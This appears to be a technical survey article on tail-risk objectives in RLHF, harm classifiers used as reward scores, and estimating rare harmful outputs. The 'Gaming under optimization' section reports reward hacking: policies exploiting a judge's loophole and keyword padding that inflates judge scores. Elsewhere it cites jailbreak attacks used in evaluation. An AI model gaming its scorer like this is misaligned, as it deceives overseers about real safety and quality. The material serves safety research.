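# Tail-risk objectives in language model fine-tuning and reward modeling

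## Expected-reward training and the rare harmful output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stage of training that uses people's judgments of a language model's answers to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Standard RLHF maximizes the expected reward, which is the average reward over the prompts in a training set and the outputs the model might give. A tail-risk objective replaces that average with a quantity that depends mainly or only on the worst outcomes, such as the mean score of the worst 1% of outputs. The idea comes from finance, where portfolio managers use such quantities to limit large losses.

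A model that gives ten million answers a day and fails severely in one of every 100,000 produces a hundred severe failures daily, while its average score hardly changes. Tail-risk objectives are meant to reduce such failures. Whether they prevent more of them than ordinary training does is less clear, and depends on what ordinary training already does about them.

### From demonstrations to a reward

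A pretrained language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on prompts paired with human-written answers, so that the model learns to imitate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the limits of this step. Good written answers are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt to new criteria, and qualities such as harmlessness or tone seldom have one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

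The next step therefore collects comparisons. In an example that the survey takes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, usually a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and output y. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices people make. With y_w for the preferred output and y_l for the other,

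$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this formula, people are equally likely to choose either of two outputs with the same reward. With a reward gap of 1, they choose the higher-reward output about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula, which means maximizing the average of log σ(gap) over all pairs.

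The formula uses only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Large differences are also hard to measure, because the curve flattens. A gap of 5 predicts that people choose the better output 99.3% of the time and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%, so under either gap, people would often choose the better output in all of a hundred comparisons. Comparisons can therefore show that a dangerous output is worse than a dull one without showing how much worse. The size of the gap then depends on details of the fit, such as when training stops, and so does any average of rewards.

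### Maximizing the average

In the last step the language model becomes a policy, π(y | x), a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training changes the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

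The reference policy π_ref is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, the policy can drift toward outputs that score well by exploiting errors in the reward model rather than by being better. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples outputs from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward those that score better than expected. It limits the size of each update.

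It is tempting to conclude that such training must neglect rare harm. The mathematics is kinder to it than that. If the policy could set the probability of every output freely, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose β is 0.5 and one harmful output scores 3 points below the other outputs for its prompt, which all have the same score. The solution multiplies the harmful output's probability by about e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, so a failure that occurred once in 1,000 samples would occur about once in 400,000. This factor depends on the reward gap and β, and hardly at all on how rare the output was to begin with.

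Real training falls short of this solution, partly because it learns only from the outputs it samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that RLHF generally samples from the model itself and may seldom draw a low-reward output, so rare failures produce few updates. An output with probability 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 draws, and the update from that draw competes with updates from the other 9,999 because all outputs share the same parameters. The reward model also has to score the harmful output as harmful, and the human comparisons used to train it may include nothing similar.

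Developers who worry about harm often add a harm penalty or limit average harm. The penalty is a weight λ times a harm score, a number from a classifier or cost model that is higher for worse outputs. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) objects that good outputs can offset bad ones under a limit on the average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) likewise objects that very safe responses make room in the average for a few very harmful ones. More sampling would not fix this, because the resulting policy could be optimal under the objective.

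### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The remedy in both works is a measure that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made practical for investment portfolios. Let C be a cost, such as the harm score of a random output, and let α be the tail fraction, so that α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Value at risk (VaR) is the threshold where that tail begins:

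$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{c : P(C \le c) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which much of the finance literature knows as expected shortfall, is the average cost within the worst α share. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the single worst outcome. (Rockafellar and Uryasev index both measures by the confidence level 1 − α, so their 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to tails of 10%, 5% and 1%.)

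For a reward R, the bad outcomes are in the lower tail, so the definitions used for a cost are reversed. VaR is the smallest value z with P(R ≤ z) ≥ α, CVaR is the average of the lowest α share of rewards, and the goal of training is to raise CVaR. If the reward is minus the cost, the CVaR of the reward is minus the CVaR of the cost.

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the threshold before averaging beyond it, and the threshold moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that one optimization delivers both. For rewards and for costs respectively, with (z)₊ for z when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

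$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - R)_+\big]\Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

This works for rewards because the expression peaks when a share α of the rewards lies below η. While η is below every possible reward, the second term is zero, so a small increase in η raises the expression by the same amount. Once some rewards lie below η, the second term subtracts that increase times P(R < η)/α, so the expression keeps rising only until P(R < η) reaches α. The best η is therefore the VaR, and the value at the peak is the average of the rewards in the tail.

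One can replace the expectation with an average over samples, and optimizing the decision and η together gives the same result as optimizing CVaR directly. This makes the formula attractive for fine-tuning, where η can be learned alongside the policy.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose two policies each have ten equally likely outputs. All ten of policy A's outputs have a harm score of 0.2. Nine of policy B's outputs have a score of 0.12, and one has a score of 0.92.

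| Measure of harm | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

A harm penalty proportional to the score subtracts 0.2λ from the expected reward of both policies, for any weight λ. If they are equally helpful and equally far from the reference policy, expected-reward training does not favor either one. VaR does worse and ranks B as safer, because nine of B's ten outputs score at or below 0.12 and VaR ignores how bad the tenth is. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that VaR can also rate two portfolios together as riskier than the sum of their separate risks, and that it can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio, which makes it hard to optimize. CVaR rates B as riskier than A, but the gap shrinks as α grows because the average includes more ordinary outputs alongside the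 bad one.

The worst 20% of policy B's outputs are the one at 0.92 and one of the nine at 0.12, so its CVaR is their average, 0.52. The formula gives the same value at η = 0.12: 0.12 + (1/0.2) × 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.52. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR. Policy B's 20% VaR is 0.12, and every output is at or beyond it, so the shortcut gives the plain mean, 0.2, instead of 0.52.

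Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, warns against this confusion. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, traced it to jumps in the loss distribution. Most definitions of expected shortfall agree when losses vary continuously, but they can differ when many outcomes share one value. The correct version counts only as much of the tied group as is needed to fill the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu, Wu and colleagues both give the shortcut as their definition. This makes little difference when scores are fine-grained and rarely tie, but it would matter for a harm score with only a few levels.

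### What the tail is a tail of

Papers on language models use "the worst 10%" to mean the worst 10% of at least four different things, so the phrase is unclear unless the paper specifies which one. A method that helps with one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious way to define the tail is over prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues observe that most users write innocuous prompts and a minority write toxic ones, and they report their main results on the worst-scoring prompts. Focusing on these prompts doesn't address the case where the same prompt gets a safe answer 999 times and, by chance, a dangerous one the thousandth time.

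An unlucky draw is a rare harmful output among repeated samples for one prompt. Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned method addresses this case by taking the CVaR over the policy's possible outputs for a fixed prompt, then averaging over prompts. Because of that average, a few prompts that nearly always produce harmful outputs can still have little effect on the objective if many others produce harmless ones.

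The gap between the two can be very wide. For example, two models might each face 100 equally common prompts, where a harmful output has a harm score of 1 and any other output scores 0. The first model always gives a harmful output on one prompt and never on the rest, while the second has a 1% chance of a harmful output on every prompt.

| Measure of harm | Always fails on one prompt | Fails once in 100 on every prompt |
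|---|---|---|
| Mean over everything | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst 1% of prompts, by their average harm | 1 | 0.01 |
| Worst 1% of samples for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.01 | 1 |
| Worst 1% of all outputs pooled | 1 | 1 |

Pooling outputs across prompts catches both. The training algorithm of Chaudhary and colleagues comes close to this, since it draws one output for each prompt in a batch and keeps the lowest scores from the whole batch. Pooling has a weakness, however, when the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Annotators compare outputs to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every output for one prompt and none for another would not change the model's fit. Such a shift doesn't affect which policy has the best average or which outputs are worst within a prompt, but it can change which prompts fill the pooled tail. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the problem by using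 sentiment and toxicity classifiers, whose scores are comparable across prompts.

Human ratings can also form a distribution, even for a single output. Nine people may find a joke harmless and a tenth find it vicious. A standard reward model reduces such a split to one number. If 60% of choices favor one output over another, the fitted gap between their scores is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, whether every judge is unsure or the judges form two groups with firm, opposing preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) instead fits a distribution of scores and applies risk aversion to it, which penalizes outputs whose ratings may depend on "hidden context". This term refers to circumstances that affected the judges' choices but are missing from the data. When all judges agree that an output is terrible, there is no spread to penalize, and the method gives no further information about how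 often the policy produces that output.

Finally, the tail can be defined over possible reward models. Any finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions, which may differ most on unusual outputs. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring this uncertainty, criticizes standard reward models for giving a single score and ignoring the uncertainty. The most common remedy is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. This misses any error that all the models share, and even if they all give a rare harmful output a low score, training does not sample that output any more often.

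Disagreement among judges and disagreement among reward models are easy to confuse, since both appear as a spread of scores for one output. Collecting more comparisons can distinguish them, because it should narrow the range of plausible reward models but will not make people with different values agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures them separately, using the variation among several annotations of the same action for judges and the variation across an ensemble of value estimates for reward models.

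A tail objective should be compared with an average reward that includes a harm penalty, both on how much each reduces rare harm and on how much helpfulness each gives up. The penalty is a stronger alternative than the two-policy example suggests. It cannot distinguish A from B, but other policies are available to a developer. Raising λ may lead to a policy with nine outputs at 0.05 and one at 0.3. Its worst-10% average is 0.3, far below B's, even though the objective has no term for the tail. A tail objective is worth its extra complexity only if it reduces rare harm further at the same level of helpfulness.

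## Toxicity and harm classifiers as the score

Tail objectives and harm penalties both need a harm score for each output. Even a short training run can sample tens of thousands of outputs, too many for people to rate, so another model scores them. That model's errors become part of the objective, and they are most damaging among the highest scores, because a tail objective is computed from those.

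### Where the scores come from

Perspective API is a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help moderate comment sections. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026). Jigsaw trained it on online comments that annotators had labeled for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Under that definition, polite instructions for making a weapon may not count as toxic.

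The service returns a score between 0 and 1 that expresses the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the harm is severe. Jigsaw scales the scores against a set of comments of which half are toxic, so the confidence applies to an even split that no real set of outputs resembles. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a threat in the third paragraph of a long answer may not affect the score.

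Jigsaw is closing the Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of operation, with no new access requests after February 2026 and no help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun experiments that relied on the API. Hartmann and colleagues released saved scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference.

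Detoxify, a family of models from 2020, is the open alternative that researchers use most. It includes toxic-bert, a BERT language model fine-tuned to score the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Detoxify's training data come from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it also reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Anyone can download the weights, and a saved copy will keep giving the same scores, but it will not detect new slurs unless someone retrains it.

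Cost models are closer to what fine-tuning needs, because their training data are answers from language models. BeaverTails, a public dataset from 2023, contains human judgments of harm that are separate from judgments of helpfulness. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that maximizes helpfulness under a limit on average harm, trains its cost model C on two kinds of judgment: which of two outputs is more harmful, and whether each one is safe. If y₁ is the more harmful output, and s is +1 for an unsafe output and −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair is

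$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to harm. The other two push the scores of unsafe outputs above zero and those of safe outputs below it, which sets a zero point that comparisons alone don't determine.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five outputs for one prompt have five labels but ten possible comparisons, and a safe output that loses several comparisons to even safer ones can end up with a positive cost. They call this a structural flaw, which seems too strong. Costs of −1 to −5 would both rank five safe outputs correctly and keep them all below zero, so the error must come from an imperfect fit.

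In one striking error that Pandit and colleagues describe, Safe RLHF's cost model gave a score of 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of those words. They trained a replacement using only safe and unsafe labels, and report that it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time on a test set they built.

The newest scorers are language models used as judges. Some are general models given a grading instruction, so their scores depend on its wording. Others are guard models, which developers fine-tune to label a prompt or a response "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the harm score. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compare many guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and note that the labeled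 training data are often proprietary. These four have open weights, and developers still release new versions. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the only model name it offers refers to the latest version, so the model behind that name can change.

### False alarms and rare harm

Scoring errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average over all outputs, but not in an average over the tail. Suppose that all outputs are equally harmless and that the scorer adds a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is still correct, but the 1% of outputs with the highest harm scores are in the tail only because of error, and their scores are 0.27 too high on average.

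Even when some outputs are harmful, most of the outputs a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

| False alarms among harmless outputs | Flagged outputs per 100,000 | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful |
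|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

Most of the tail is real harm only if the false-alarm rate is below the harm rate. Small changes in the number of errors also matter when harm is uncommon. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports results on a test set of 945 responses, 6.5% of them harmful. Fifteen more false alarms and one more miss lowered the guard model's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, from 0.689 to 0.568.

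Training on the worst 1% of the 100,000 outputs means training on the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs. If false alarms score as high as real harm, about 83 of those 1,000 are harmful. The other 917 are false alarms, perhaps frank medical answers or quotations from a crime novel. Training makes these less likely too, so the policy becomes less helpful and only slightly safer. The result would be much better if the harmful outputs had the highest scores of the flagged outputs.

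*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence on that point. Its authors ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They kept only the outputs that an automated judge had scored above 0.5 out of 1, and people then rated these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Of 6,642 flagged outputs, the raters found 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round, but it also notes that there were fewer outputs at each higher rating, which fits the counts.)

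Four other judges then classified a selection of these outputs, half of them harmful, and on average did only slightly better than chance. For one judge and one attacked model, the AUROC (the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

Attacks distort outputs, so ordinary samples may be easier to judge. The raters assessed whether the model complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work. Still, the first judge had already removed the easy cases, and a tail objective also removes them when it keeps only the highest scores. A classifier's accuracy on a general test set is weak evidence of its accuracy on the samples that remain.

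### Ranking and calibration

A scorer ranks well if it gives more harmful outputs higher scores. It is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 preserves the ranking but ruins the calibration. The ranking alone determines which outputs belong to the worst 1%, but the value of CVaR depends on the scores themselves, and so does any limit a developer sets on it.

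Guard models often rank outputs well but give them unreliable scores. On answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset related to BeaverTails, Lek and colleagues found that the smallest ShieldGemma model scored 90.9 out of 100 for ranking across all thresholds. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful outputs found, was only 26.2. Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking score, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.138 on average, compared with 0.088 for the guard model they propose. Because that average can hide errors in the tail, they also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, and Qwen3Guard again did considerably worse than their model.

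Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows what poor calibration does during training. He fine-tuned a small model that answers questions about images and text, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. Training had two limits: at most 10% harmful answers to harmful requests, and at most 10% refusals of benign ones. Each limit had a multiplier, a penalty weight that changed after every step according to

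$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.5\,(\text{measured rate} - 0.10), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 10.$$

A small open language model supplied the measured rates. It ranked harmful responses well, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90, but it overstated refusal. On benign prompts, its average refusal probability was 0.18, while a stronger judge measured a rate of 0.02. Refusals therefore appeared to exceed the limit at every step. An excess of 0.08 adds 0.04 to the multiplier per step, or 3.2 over the 80 training steps, and the multiplier actually rose to 2.8.

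The growing penalty discouraged refusals unnecessarily, which worked against the limit on harm. Averaged over three runs, 7.6% of answers to held-out harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% after ordinary GRPO without limits. Han then collected labels for a few hundred training responses and fitted a non-decreasing map from raw scores to actual rates. With this map, the refusal multiplier stayed near zero and the rate of harmful answers fell to 4.8%. Over-refusal on 100 held-out benign queries was 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of about three queries.

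To rule out ranking as the cause, Han distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 increased it, and both multipliers rose to their cap of 10. Cubing each probability reduced it, and the harm multiplier fell to zero, which left harm no lower than in training without a limit. All three runs of each version had the same outcome.

Calibrating the limit was not enough by itself. Ordinary GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier, and harm was still 10.2% with the calibrated limit. Reaching 4.8% required standardizing the reward and the harm penalty separately before adding them.

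Han's limits apply to average rates of several percent. The same repair would be harder for rare harm, because 200 randomly chosen labels would include on average only 0.2 outputs from the worst 0.1%, too few to fit the top of a calibration map.

### Bias, missed harm and drift

Some classifier errors affect particular groups of people. Hartmann and colleagues collect the best-known cases, which were reported between 2018 and 2021. Jigsaw reported in 2018 that its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Studies from 2019 and 2021 found that toxicity classifiers flag African-American English too often, and in another 2021 study Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective also misses implicit hate, which readers recognize from background knowledge rather than from offensive words. Training on the worst scores of such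 a classifier would teach a policy to avoid a dialect or mentions of gay people, but not implicit hate.

Guard models have similar problems. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared automatic labels of 300 responses with human ones. Qwen3Guard's labels matched the human ones for 95% of the Levantine Arabic responses but only 77.5% of those in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters. Arabizi responses are hard for people to label too, since the two human annotators agreed on only 75% of them. In Lek and colleagues' tests, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts, such as "how to kill a mosquito", that contain alarming words.

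A response's style can affect its harm score as much as its content does. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), a safety method replaced flat refusals with answers that engage with the topic, and Llama Guard then sometimes flagged more outputs as unsafe. The paper attributes this to the change of style but concedes that it cannot rule out real harm without human ratings. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that guard models can also make the opposite error, rating a response as safe when it opens with a refusal and then gives unsafe help.

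Missed harm is a more serious error than a false alarm for a tail objective, because a harmful output with a low score never enters the tail. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions, as a safety reward. Whenever Jev confidently disagreed with human labels, it had missed a harmful response, and it missed 11.2% of all harmful responses this way. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9%, and WildGuard 12.4%.

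Scores also change when a provider updates its classifier. In 2023, researchers used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without a version number, and 49% fewer prompts now counted as toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public leaderboard. If a tail method was tested before the update and a harm penalty after it, their scores could differ because of the update alone.

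### Gaming under optimization

Training can lower harm scores by making outputs less harmful or by shifting them toward harm that the classifier misses, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two. How soon training finds such a loophole depends on what the policy already samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) illustrates this using problems with known answers, where the only reward came from a judge built to accept any answer lacking the required box around it. A policy seeded to produce such answers began exploiting the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge. Methods that deliberately sample rare outputs may therefore uncover a scorer's loopholes sooner, along with the rare harm.

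Gaming the score does not require changing a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated prompt optimizer found that a judge favored certain keywords. It then made every answer open with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding content.

Picking the highest of many scores has a related effect, since more attempts give more chances for a false alarm. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the paper corrected for the judge's false alarms. Any measure that takes the worst of k samples is exposed to the same problem.

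### Checking the scorer

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate with a judge that was not used in training. Han used a larger language model that never supplied the reward. But he had fitted his calibration map to that model's labels, so he repeated the experiment with a map fitted to a different model's labels. In the training variant he used for this check, harm was 6.6% with the new map and 6.1% with the original, a difference that chance could explain.

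Adding a held-out judge or combining several classifiers helps only if their errors differ. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently missed, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same pattern among its judges. On outputs that all the other judges got wrong, the accuracies it lists for the remaining judge range from 17% to 30%, well below chance, and averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. A second classifier catches some errors, but its agreement with the first is only weak evidence that an output is safe.

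Human audits do not share these blind spots, but they are small. In Han's audit, one annotator labeled 200 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. The main judge flagged 72% of the responses the annotator considered harmful, and the annotator agreed with 81% of the judge's flags. Adjusting for these errors raised most harm rates slightly and did not change the order of the trained models. Benchmark labels need the same scrutiny. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tested detectors for attack prompts, checked the labels of HarmBench and another common benchmark by hand and found that they did not reliably track actionable harm.

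Auditors need far fewer labels to detect false alarms in the tail than to find harmful outputs the classifier missed. In the earlier example, 200 labels drawn from the flagged outputs would include about 17 harmful ones, enough to show that most of the tail consists of false alarms. The 10 harmful outputs that the classifier missed are among 98,911 unflagged ones, so an auditor sampling those at random would have to read nearly 10,000, on average, for each one found.

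## Measuring how bad the worst outputs are

The simplest measure of a model's worst outputs is the highest harm score among several outputs sampled for each prompt. This works for harm that turns up in a few dozen samples, but rarer harm has to be estimated indirectly.

### The worst of k samples

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the two measures that became standard for toxicity. They took about 100,000 sentence beginnings from web pages, sampled 25 continuations of each from a model, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one score reaches 0.5. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48, so nearly half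 of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

Researchers still report both measures, but on toxic prompts they now provide little information because the scores are close to the ceiling. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) gives toxicity probabilities of 95.6% for Bloom 7B, 98.4% for Gemma 7B and 99.5% for Mistral 7B. Some papers add a plain average, such as the toxic fraction, which *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes as the share of all outputs that the scorer classifies as toxic. For models trained to refuse harmful requests, recent work on rare harm instead estimates the probability of a harmful output for each prompt.

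Any worst-of-k measure depends heavily on k. If each sample has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output among k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per sample becomes 22% over 25 samples.

| Chance of harm per sample | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

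The expected maximum also rises with the number of samples. Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 unprompted samples from GPT-2 and 0.65 over 100 samples from the same model.

The formula above converts between values of k for a single prompt, but not for an average over prompts. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 would result if every prompt had a 2.6% chance of a toxic continuation per sample, but also if 48% of the prompts always produced one and the rest never did. The overall share of toxic outputs would be 2.6% in the first case and 48% in the second.

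### Worst-of-k as a weighted average of quantiles

The expected maximum is closely related to CVaR. Let F be the distribution function of the harm score for one prompt, and F⁻¹(q) its q-quantile, so that F⁻¹(0.9) is the VaR for the worst 10%. One way to draw a score is to draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and take F⁻¹(U). Since F⁻¹ never decreases, the highest of k scores comes from the highest of k such numbers. That number is at most q only if all k of them are, which has probability q^k, so its density is kq^(k−1). Therefore

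$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C_1,\dots,C_k)\big] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(q)\; k\,q^{\,k-1}\, dq .$$

The weights kq^(k−1) integrate to 1 and never fall as q rises, so the expected maximum is a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of quantiles that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. When k = 1, the expected maximum is the mean. CVaR is also a spectral risk measure, with weight 1/α on each quantile in the worst α fraction and zero on the rest.

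The expected maximum of k = 25 samples puts 22% of its weight on the worst 1% of outputs, 64% on the worst 4%, and 93% on the worst 10%. CVaR at α = 0.04 puts all of its weight on the worst 4%. Neither measure gives any quantile a weight above 25, so the expected maximum cannot exceed this CVaR. If scores cannot be negative, it is also at least 64% of the CVaR. Worst-of-25 is therefore similar to the worst-4% average, but with some weight on less bad outputs. It is a poor guide to the worst 0.1%, which gets only 2.5% of the weight.

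### How few samples lie in a small tail

One can estimate CVaR directly by sorting n scores and averaging the highest αn. With a thousand samples, that average uses ten scores for the worst 1% and one score for the worst 0.1%.

Suppose a harmful output scores 1, any other output scores 0, and 0.5% of outputs are harmful. The true CVaR for the worst 1% is 0.5, because half of that tail is harmful. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains about five harmful ones, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.22. A result of 0.1 or 0.9 would not be very surprising. With 10,000 outputs, the standard error is still about 0.07.

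Finding no harmful outputs in a sample is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At 95% confidence, 25 sampled outputs with none harmful are compatible with a harm rate of up to 11%, and 10,000 with a rate of up to 0.03%. A model that gives ten million answers a day would produce 3,000 harmful ones daily at a rate of 0.03%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to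 27%.

As with any worst-of-k measure, false alarms by the automated judge can inflate these shares. A judge that flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

### Importance sampling from a less safe copy

Ten thousand samples per prompt take too much compute for routine testing and are often still too few. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, in which harmful outputs are common, and then correct for the difference between the two models. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and they call the copy's output distribution the proposal.

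Write p for the target model, q for the proposal, and h(y) for the judge's verdict, 1 if output y is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k outputs drawn from q, the estimate for prompt x is

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\, h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot\mid x).$$

Each harmful output has a weight equal to its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. If harmful outputs have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the target and 1 in 10 under the proposal, and the proposal raises the probability of each by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling from the target would need about 500,000 outputs to find as many. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce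 every harmful output that the target can.

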